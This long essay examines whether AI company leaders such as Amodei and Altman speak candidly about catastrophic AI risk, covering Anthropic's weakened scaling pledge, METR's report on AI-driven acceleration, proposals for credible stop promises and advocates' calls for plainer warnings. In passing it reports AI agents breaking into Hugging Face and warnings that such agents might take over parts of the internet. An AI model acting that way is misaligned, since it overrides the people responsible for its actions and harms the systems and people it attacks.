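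The reversal is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders do not believe their own warnings, because the reasons they gave for it repeat the builders' defence. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders should not rely on a promise the company can rewrite when keeping it becomes burdensome.

### Anthropic's speed

Nine months later, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. At the company's invitation, it spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and it published its report on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the models had been improving on a combined index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training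 compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a sign of "dramatic acceleration" if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it. An estimate of 1.9 with that interval could be above or below this threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Under the current policy, crossing it calls for more security research, closer monitoring and outside review. The old policy had a similar threshold, and staff generally understood that crossing it would require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development or doing something with much the same effect. Anthropic therefore gave up its pledge months before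 it might have had to honour it.

The finding looks bad beside Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but it doesn't prove hypocrisy. He made that call in September 2026, after most of the period METR measured had passed, and he was asking companies to coordinate. Anthropic's conduct since the call is a fairer test, and the first evidence is its six-week training delay.

Anthropic redacted much of the report, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it also implies that a careful company's discoveries can speed up its rivals, which is one way r could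 rise.

### What a credible promise to stop would contain

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added a new promise in parentheses: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he also rejects a general pause.

The promise makes sense under the worked example. If Anthropic's AI were as dangerous as everyone else's, the risk when it led would be 20% instead of 10%. Its leadership would then bring no benefit, and any extra competition would do harm. But the condition is very hard to meet. Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25% while believing that safe AI is possible, so the risk could presumably rise well above that without obliging him to stop. He would also have to explain why stopping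 would help then, after Kaplan said in February that it would help no one.

| | Pledge before February 2026 | Amodei's statement of November 2026 | A credible promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models outrun the required safeguards | Anthropic no longer believes that safe AI is possible | A result that outsiders can observe |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic | An independent body with full access |
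| What stops | Training and deployment | Not specified | Named activities, including internal use, with terms for restarting |
| If rivals continue | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Not specified | An exit that the company must use openly |
| Changes to the promise | Anthropic may revise it | No procedure | Advance notice and outside consent |

An independent judge matters most, because the trigger is worthless if the company alone decides whether it has occurred. METR (2026) showed why in May, when it reviewed the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and it criticised the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Amodei now wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, which would give a judge much of the information it needs, but not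 the power to stop anything.

A promise also needs to allow for what rivals do, or the company will abandon it under pressure. In 2023 METR proposed an exception, quoted by Karnofsky, for a company that carried on because others were doing so. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was "no longer safe". Few chief executives would want to sign that statement, so the exception would be hard to abuse. Under its present policy, Anthropic instead promises some stronger measures if it can be confident that other relevant developers are adopting them too.

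Even a well-drafted promise is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it, and embarrassment was not enough to preserve the 2023 pledge. Amodei also supports a law that would block the training of models above a given capability until their safeguards caught up. Such a law would bind the company whether or not its leaders still agreed with it.

### Discredited or more alarming

Some listeners think a warning about a technology deserves little attention when it comes from someone who keeps building it. They are more suspicious when that person stands to profit. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could discuss the weakened policy at length without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares. That stake is a good reason to discount his assurance that Anthropic would stop.

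Others find the warning more frightening because the speaker keeps building the technology. They reason that if people who fear it don't stop, the pressures on them must be very strong, and less fearful people will hold back even less. One reader of the new policy argued that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to give up measures that were good for human survival, it ought to be "screaming from the rooftops". The columnist Parmy Olson also thought that Amodei's response fell short of the danger. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) noted his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

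The more alarming reading assumes that the leaders are trapped, as they say they are, but they may simply prefer to win. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, wrote after METR's report that "the labs could choose to stop". The difference matters less to a legislator than it seems, because in either case someone else has to make the leaders stop. Karnofsky granted this in his defence of the new policy, writing that "we can't leave this up to the companies" was also true. One of his readers wished he had given the point more prominence than a single sentence two-thirds of the way down.

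## What the leaders say about when to speak

In essays and interviews, company leaders have given five main reasons why they warn about AI and why they sometimes hold back: a duty to be honest, a wish to prepare the public, influence over the law, fear of causing panic, and fear of losing credibility.

These explanations come from people with a stake in how others judge them. A leader may remember his motives as better than they were, or give a true reason that mattered less than one he left out. Amodei's essays are also partly company documents. He thanked "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on the January 2026 essay, and Anthropic released legislative proposals alongside the June one. Readers can still compare what a leader said at different times and ask what his company needed each time.

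### Duty and preparation

In May 2025, while predicting heavy losses of entry-level office jobs, Amodei told Axios that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He also said that "the first step is warn", because he thought workers would be a little better off just from hearing the warning.

These two reasons can conflict. A duty to be honest applies even if nobody listens, but someone who speaks to prepare the public might keep quiet when a warning would only frighten people who can do nothing about it. Amodei gave both reasons without ranking them, so neither explains why he chose that moment.

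Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his new models' ability to write code, which Axios called an irony. He also suggested taxing AI companies, perhaps at 3% of revenue each time someone uses a model, and pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. This is weak evidence that he was sincere, because nobody was about to enact the tax. Axios also reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same concern about jobs, which is better evidence. It didn't name them, but if the report is right, other executives shared Amodei's worry and he was unusual in voicing it publicly.

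A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again called openness about risk his duty. He argued that people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should". He disagreed with people in the industry who had concluded from the public's hostility that AI needed "better marketing".

Amodei was gentler about jobs. He wrote he had never meant to be a "prophet of doom", and that Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with their existing staff. A month earlier, Lichtenberg (2026) had described him as "changing the narrative", in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The gentler message suited a company that sells to employers and was approaching a share sale. But Amodei did not withdraw his warning, and still saw a decent possibility of lasting job losses.

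### Staying credible

Amodei gave his fullest advice on how to talk about risk in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he set out three rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

- Avoid "doomerism". He means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk.
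- Acknowledge uncertainty. AI may advance more slowly than he expects, and the dangers may never appear.
- Intervene as surgically as possible. Laws can destroy economic value, can backfire, and can coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right.

The rules are mainly about credibility. After the backlash against the sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024, Amodei wants warnings that can stay credible when political opinion shifts. In a footnote he claims that Anthropic cautiously advocated the same evidence-based approach whether or not the subject was popular.

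His tone has varied more than that suggests. He says he published a hopeful essay in October 2024 because people needed something inspiring to fight for, and neither enthusiasts for faster AI nor safety advocates had given them that. In January 2026 he wrote that he had always tried to tell the truth about the situation but was now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency". Both statements may be accurate, but they imply that he was less explicit with his earlier readers.

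He also breaks his own rules in places. He complains of language reminiscent of science fiction, then describes an AI that exterminates humanity because it has concluded that it is playing a video game. He warns against treating doom as inevitable, but calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Some readers wondered why he was so much surer about the politics of a slowdown than about how AI will behave, when both are hard to predict.

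Mowshowitz objected to the rules themselves. He thought Amodei was presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". This is a drawback of the first rule, because a chief executive who calls blunter people unreasonable may protect his credibility by reducing theirs, and some of them have no product to sell.

Amodei wrote that many people had advised Anthropic to stop criticising government policy, in case the government retaliated. He replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year since it began speaking up. That is a good answer to a nervous investor, but it weakens the case for his sincerity because it suggests that speaking up did Anthropic no financial harm. However, the valuation may have risen for unrelated reasons and despite his candour.

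Anthropic did suffer a heavy loss a month later, when the Trump administration barred it from federal contracts. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) attributes the ban to the company's refusal to lift restrictions on using its model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The episode is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to those restrictions than of what a company loses by warning about extinction.

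### Waiting for evidence

In the June essay, Amodei gives two reasons why Anthropic had asked governments for so little, even though he thought AI might threaten humanity. The first is that few people would have listened. Judged by what it could do at the time, AI looked like another consumer app or cryptocurrency, and policymakers saw no need to intervene. The second is that nobody knew what a good law would contain. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the main risks.

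Anthropic therefore asked for measures that would "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports, and data on jobs. Transparency laws would make companies disclose their tests and report serious incidents, and this information would provide the evidence for stricter rules later.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had, he wrote, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He now wanted mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, and he wanted the government to be able to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He reserved even stronger measures for a time when AI threatened humanity as a whole.

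Amodei had committed to this approach before Mythos appeared. In January he wrote that "much more significant action" might become necessary if there were stronger evidence of concrete danger, so he was not making up an excuse in June for his earlier caution. But he had never said how much evidence would be enough, and the evidence he chose was a demonstration of his own company's product.

Waiting also fits badly with his complaint that legislatures are slow. Suppose Congress needs two years to pass a law, and convincing evidence appears one year before the dangerous models do. A leader who waits for the evidence before asking for a law gets it a year after the models arrive. Asking two years earlier would put the law in place a year before them, but he would have little evidence to persuade people with, and the law might regulate the wrong thing. Transparency laws are meant to shorten the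 delay, but Amodei judged in June that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

His view of slowing down changed faster. In January he allowed only a "slight moderation" in speed, which he thought democracies could manage if they denied chips to their rivals. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down. He again gave new evidence as his reason. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he warned that a more capable version of the group of agents that had broken into Hugging Face might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. By then Anthropic was also one of the two leading companies and had less to fear from a coordinated slowdown than a company trying to catch up. The timing doesn't show which consideration mattered more to him.

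### Altman's changes of tone

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, Altman explained "why machine intelligence is something we should be afraid of" to prepare his readers for a policy argument. He had planned to write only about what to do, but people who read his drafts convinced him that he had to explain the danger first. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

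In 2023 Altman testified to the US Senate and signed the extinction statement. By June 2025 he sounded much more cheerful, still admitting the dangers but giving them less weight. In a new essay he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear (Jackson, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*), but he dwelt on the discoveries to come. The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interpreted the essay as a "strategically-timed counternarrative" to public anxiety and to Amodei's warnings about jobs. That motive is the commentator's guess; Altman did not state it. In July he appeared on Theo Von's podcast, where he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI while offering a hopeful view of the future (Fortune, 2025).

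In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home in the middle of the night. Nobody was hurt. Within hours Altman published a post in which he called fear of AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) reported. He also wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

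Altman was referring to a critical New Yorker profile of him, which he called "incendiary". He later withdrew that word, saying it was a bad choice after a tough day, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. Mother Jones pointed out that he had offered no evidence that the profile caused the attack, and objected that he was treating investigative reporting as a dishonest tactic.

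Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* made the better objection that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms, and that he did so again in the post in which he called for calm.

The suspect's writings strengthened that objection. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that the 20-year-old police arrested had published an essay about human extinction through AI, called "A Eulogy for Man". He had also joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, where a moderator warned him about one of his messages. PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them.

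Fear of panic is therefore a serious reason to choose words carefully, but one attack is not enough evidence that leaders should warn less. If PauseAI is right, silence from the companies could make violence more likely, because frightened people would conclude that nobody in charge was listening. Amodei drew a narrower lesson two months after the attack, writing that leaders should direct public concern towards constructive solutions before it became "formless anger and violence".

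Altman's tone darkened again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In early September he told Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters", but that he didn't want "to go too doomer". He described OpenAI's leaders as "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to be accurate and to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism, which is close to Amodei's first rule. He also asked listeners to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming. This claim both warned about the models and advertised them, and outsiders could not check it.

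| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Not yet founded |
| May 2023 | Signs the extinction statement | Leading the market with ChatGPT |
| June–July 2025 | Grants the dangers, stresses the benefits | A rival is warning of mass job losses |
| April 2026 | Fear is justified, but people should calm their rhetoric | Public anger over a military contract; an attack on his home |
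| September 2026 | Safety must set the pace | Its agents have broken into another company |
| November 2026 | Repeating the last four years would be "very bad" | California is suing; its main rival is about to sell shares |

Altman's tone changed with OpenAI's circumstances, but also with the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in was a reason both to worry more about AI and to show regulators that OpenAI took safety seriously. Altman denied that this single incident had changed his view. He told Allen he was urging caution because progress was so rapid and the models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities.

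Altman did begin to describe costs OpenAI would bear. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would stand up to investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop, and that a share sale before 2027 would be "ill-timed" because of safety concerns. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that, in another interview that month, he put safety ahead of business pressure in deciding how fast to move. Postponing the sale is more persuasive than the promise about investors because OpenAI had to act on it at once. The postponement is still ambiguous evidence, since a company under investigation for a break-in has ordinary financial reasons to wait.

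On 23 September, Altman and Amodei both addressed the United Nations Security Council and urged governments to cooperate (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). According to Rai, Altman warned that AI might advance faster than people could monitor it, or that one company, country or person might use it to impose its will on everyone else. He asked for international standards and faster reporting of incidents, aiming to influence law.

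Altman also continued to offer reassurance. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* that he said in October that people who want AI will have to accept some harm. At the New York Times' DealBook conference in November, he said that more caution was warranted but disputed the idea that people cannot align increasingly powerful AI with human goals. Business Today reported that he and Brockman also rejected a gradual handover of control to AI.

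Sam Altman was asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe the day before the company's shares began trading. He replied, "I don't know", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A rival gains from raising that doubt just before a share sale. But Altman added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, and he used the point to argue for shared standards and more openness between companies.

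### Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman

Hassabis speaks mainly to prepare governments and companies. At a Dublin summit in October 2026, he described recent break-ins by AI agents as early warning shots, Rai reported. He thought current systems could not yet do the worst damage but that major incidents might come as soon as 2027. On this reasoning, the best time to warn is after the first small accidents, when people have real examples to examine and still have time to act. He proposed an international body to assess and certify powerful systems.

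Musk has been warning for longer and has changed his position more. *Superintelligence FAQ* records that he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million of his own money for research on the danger. He later co-founded OpenAI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and built a rival company. In September 2026 he proposed that leading companies test one another's models before release. He has a commercial interest in scrutiny of his competitors, though the proposal would also let them test his models. OpenAI already claims that he is using a lawsuit to slow it down.

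Mustafa Suleyman's signature on the 2023 extinction statement shows that he thought the risk deserved priority, but not why he had decided to speak.

### The case for saying less

An executive who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely is being candid when he says so, and he would be misstating his view if he warned of one. When Jensen Huang said, as head of Nvidia, that he had never worried about AI, he was describing his state of mind, so no development in AI could prove the statement false.

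Zuckerberg's 2024 assurance about an AI takeover covered only systems due within a year, and that year passed without a catastrophe. The limit also left him free to change his mind about later systems, which is reasonable when the technology changes every few months.

There is also a public-interest case for Zuckerberg's worry in 2014 that Musk's warnings would alarm lawmakers. Legislators cannot easily judge AI themselves, so they rely on the people who build it. If those people exaggerate, a law may block useful medicines or cheaper services, and the people who would have benefited will never know what they lost. Amodei concedes part of this argument in his third rule.

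The argument works if the danger is remote. If there is even a small chance that the builders are right, legislators need to hear about the danger. Huang and Zuckerberg also have business interests at stake. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would shrink Nvidia's market, and Meta would have to comply with any law on frontier models.

Zuckerberg has spoken openly about what AI can do. Axios quoted him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He is unlikely to have said this to an audience that included programmers if his main aim was to avoid alarming people. He may regard very capable AI as a normal, if disruptive, product.

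### Checking the stated reasons

Each reason a leader gives for speaking or keeping quiet implies something about how he will behave when outsiders aren't listening, or when speaking starts to hurt him or his company.

| Stated reason | Evidence that it is real | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to be honest | He gives colleagues and the public the same estimate of the risk | He tells investors that the danger is small |
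| Preparing the public | He gives people data and advice they can use | He raises vague alarms around product launches |
| Influencing law | His lobbyists ask for the rules he praises in speeches | They work to weaken those rules |
| Fear of panic | He uses calmer words for the same facts | He leaves out the alarming facts |
| Fear of losing credibility | He says in advance what evidence would make him speak more strongly | He raises the standard once the evidence arrives |

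Private messages would be especially useful for understanding Altman's softer period in 2025. If he told colleagues then that he still feared extinction but that such talk frightened investors, his public optimism was a business decision. If the messages were just as hopeful, he had probably changed his mind. For Amodei, the most revealing documents would be Anthropic's internal discussions of what to ask Congress for in 2023 and 2024. They could show whether staff worried about badly designed laws, as he says, or mainly about the cost of complying with them.

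Lawsuits can force companies to produce such records. Musk claims that he was manipulated into funding OpenAI as a non-profit, which makes the founders' private statements about its purpose relevant to his case. California alleges in a suit filed in November 2026 that OpenAI failed to contain its experimental systems, and that case could reveal what managers knew about the danger while they were reassuring the public. Messages written before anyone expected a lawsuit deserve the most weight, because executives who expect a court to read their messages will word them as carefully as their public statements.

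Altman's candour in private has been disputed. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The company reinstated him within a week, under pressure from staff and investors. The board's complaint was about what he told its members, not about his public warnings, but the board was supposed to oversee him on the public's behalf, and it believed it couldn't rely on what he told it.

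## Safety advocates' demands for plainer statements

Many people who share the leaders' fears think the leaders still say too little. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, welcomed the chief executives' recent gestures towards a slowdown. But in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he complained that they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is and how unprepared they are".

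Advocates who agree with him want company heads to use the word "extinction", state a probability, admit that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, and promise to stop if their rivals do.

### What advocates want leaders to say

The safety researcher Peter Barnett drafted a model statement in a 2023 post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*. He wrote that three of the big companies said AI with the wrong goals might threaten humanity's existence and admitted they didn't know how to make AGI safe, yet kept trying to build it. He accepted that they might have reasons, such as wanting to build it before a less careful company or China did, or needing powerful models to learn how to align even more powerful ones.

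Barnett wanted the companies to give these reasons to the public and policymakers. In his model statement, a company says that it is trying to build AGI but wishes it did not have to, and that doing so could cause human extinction. It then lists "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping.

That list would let outsiders test the builders' defence. A company that says it builds AI only because of China, for example, would have to say what it would do if China stopped. The leaders have since given many of their reasons, but Amodei's November 2026 promise still includes no condition that outsiders can check.

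Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cares more about wording. In the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he gave examples of statements he considered brave, including "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He also suggested that heads of AI companies could say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that they are building it anyway because they expect to do it better than the next person. Amodei could not honestly say this, because he considers a halt undesirable as well as infeasible.

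Another participant complained that people who fear extinction use euphemisms, citing *AI 2027*, a published scenario that ends with AI killing almost everyone, whose authors often say only that AI "could move against humans". Company heads also use soft phrases. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Altman and Brockman wrote in November about losing control of the future. Those phrases may be accurate, however, since people could lose control of AI and survive, and "extinction" is plainer only if the speaker means it.

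Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give a better example of a leader softening his message. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they contrast Altman's 2015 blog post with his 2023 testimony to Congress, where they say he listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation but did not mention the threat to humanity's existence. Yet he signed the extinction statement within weeks, so he was willing to acknowledge the danger publicly.

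In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) called on safety organisations, and then company leaders who agreed, to say that a sane world would stop work on AGI and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. They claimed that many company leaders already said privately that progress should stop, but named none. One reply pointed out that "otherwise" could mean failing to stop today or never stopping. A person could think the first far less dangerous than the second, so a useful estimate has to specify the condition as well as the disaster.

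### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a former jewellery business owner, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) reports that he delivered a letter on 2 September asking Amodei to stop developing AI. The letter also requested a meeting, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025), and by mid-September Anthropic had not publicly responded. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes Reichstadter as saying his aim was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation".

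Michaël Trazzi began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, in support of Reichstadter. His main demand, described in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, was for Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

Reichstadter protested that Anthropic was building something its own chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk". He did not accuse Amodei of hiding the danger, and a plainer warning would not have satisfied him. Amodei's frankness had made the company's conduct harder for Reichstadter to accept.

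Trazzi asked for much less. DeepMind would have had to stop only if every major rival agreed to stop too. Such a promise could still be useful. Each company says it can't stop because the others won't, and if they all publicly promised to stop if the others did, none could keep using that excuse. Governments negotiating a halt would also know that the companies had agreed to one in principle.

The companies have since moved towards Trazzi's position. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. All three wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop simultaneously on verifiable terms. They did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Supporting a pause is also weaker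 than promising to halt. The strikes may not have contributed to the change, since AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

### How the AI Safety Index judges candour

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, tries to assess how openly companies discuss the danger. One indicator in its Index, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they explain the risk proactively and with evidence. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they speak.

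Blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements count as evidence. Technical papers, model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and tests) and formal safety frameworks do not, because other indicators cover them. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence for the latest edition until 3 June 2026 and published the edition in July. The previous edition came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

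Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade whole domains, weighting the indicators as they choose. The Index does not publish a grade for this indicator, which is one of ten in the "Information Sharing" domain. The last column shows the grades for that domain.

| Company | Record in summer 2026 | Change since winter 2025 | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent and proactive in discussing extreme risk | Sharper warnings, weaker company commitments | B+ |
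| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses it; Altman has become slightly more optimistic | Adds a proposal for containing rogue AI that copies itself | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Its leaders discuss it regularly; Google's do not | Adds Hassabis's doubts about how controllable superintelligence will be | B− |
| Meta | Historically muted | More emphasis since a change of leadership in 2025 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Company silent; leaders more engaged | None of substance | D |
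| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely discusses it | None of substance | D |
| xAI | Company silent; Musk has often warned | Adds Musk telling a jury that AI "could kill us all" | D |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff engage a little | None of substance | D− |
| Mistral | Rarely discusses it; its chief executive dismisses it | New to the Index | D− |

The domain grade is a poor guide to how frankly a company's leader speaks. xAI gets a D, although its leader is one of the industry's most persistent alarmists. The grade also reflects matters such as whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, signs voluntary codes, and answers the institute's survey. xAI did not answer the survey this time.

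Meta's improvement is also less impressive than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's earlier edition quoted Yann LeCun calling fears of extinction "complete B.S.", and the new edition removed his statements because he had left the company. The most alarming remarks it quotes from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, date from before he joined. The new edition also credits Meta for an updated safety framework, though its rules exclude such frameworks from this indicator.

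More fundamentally, the indicator rewards executives for acknowledging the risk rather than for being candid. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, says that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". If he believes this, he is being as candid as Amodei, but the Index counts his view as a failing. An executive who privately thought the danger was negligible could improve his company's record by giving frightening speeches. The Index can't detect such insincerity because it relies mainly on public material, and it doesn't measure whether the speeches changed anyone's mind.

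The graders also have their own views on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Krueger is one of the seven graders. A panel of sceptics might well have graded the same speeches differently, but the graders' opinions don't invalidate the evidence, which anyone can check.

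### The case for plain speech

Soares makes the fullest case for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by MIRI. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that recursive self-improvement could lead to superintelligence that wiped people out, starting in as little as three years.

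Soares argues that a mild proposal can make a serious warning less believable. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose paperwork. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that he describes as more or less requiring annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction.

Bayes' rule shows when this argument works. Suppose an official thinks a bill's authors are equally likely to fear extinction or to want only ordinary regulation. If people who fear extinction would propose a reporting bill 20% of the time, and ordinary regulators would do so 80% of the time, seeing the bill lowers the official's estimate that its authors fear extinction from 50% to 20%. But an official who knows that frightened people often settle for what can pass might raise the 20% likelihood to 60%, in which case his estimate would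 fall only to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but mild proposals seem to do the most damage when their authors don't explain that they are compromising.

Soares took the reactions of Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance as evidence that the drafters' message had failed. Cruz talked about falling behind China and Vance about entrenching big companies, so neither seemed to think regulation was about preventing extinction. But neither man had a vote on a California bill. One of its drafters instead concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares conceded that the episode fitted both theories.

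Soares's better evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Soares also reported that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly. This suggests that officials can be willing to hear blunt claims but still see a political risk in repeating them.

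Plain speech may also encourage others who have kept quiet. Ten advisers might all privately fear extinction but differ in how many others they need to hear before saying so. If the first needs to hear no one, the second one person, the third two, and so on, all ten end up speaking. If the second needs to hear two people instead of one, only the first speaks and looks like a crank, even though private opinion has hardly changed. Hubinger's public support for Coxon in September 2026 may be a real case of one person's bluntness encouraging another's.

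Company leaders could be especially useful if they speak out early, because everyone notices them. Soares finds the executives' warnings inadequate, but they already help his side. He tells advocates who meet a dismissive listener to point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories are worried.

### The case for moderation

Some people who work on AI policy think blunt advocates can undermine the work of more careful ones. A reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, based on conversations with people in policy jobs, calls this "poisoning the well". In its account, inexperienced campaigners visit congressional staff, show that they don't know what is politically possible, and propose something like a licensing scheme. The staff are polite but stop taking them seriously. When an established group proposes a similar scheme six months later, the staff associate it with fools.

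The same writer had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost credibility by admitting they feared an AI takeover. But he also worried that advisers might hold back their most serious warning to protect their reputations, and that officials might therefore learn of the danger too late. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a contributor who once shared Leahy and Alfour's anger says moving to Washington made her more sympathetic to people who work with government.

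On SB 1047, one of Soares's critics asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to have less chance of passing but a better effect on public discussion, though he admitted this might be hindsight. The critic also thought that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, which would explain the book's reception even if courage had made no difference. Only an experiment that varies the wording and nothing else could separate the two explanations.

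Blunt groups can also help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, and a negative one when the moderates suffer instead. Leahy and Alfour complained that Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The group that later became METR called scaling policies a "pragmatic middle ground". If the contrast with a moratorium helped those policies win acceptance, the moderates gained from calls for a halt. Leahy and Alfour considered that acceptance a loss because they thought the policies gave companies an excuse to continue.

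Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if beliefs are separated from proposals. Leahy and Alfour say that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. A critic answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as he doesn't hide his preference for $20. Another, comparing AI with climate change, argued that scientists helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt the cause. On that view, a leader should state the risk plainly but need not call for a halt he considers unwise.

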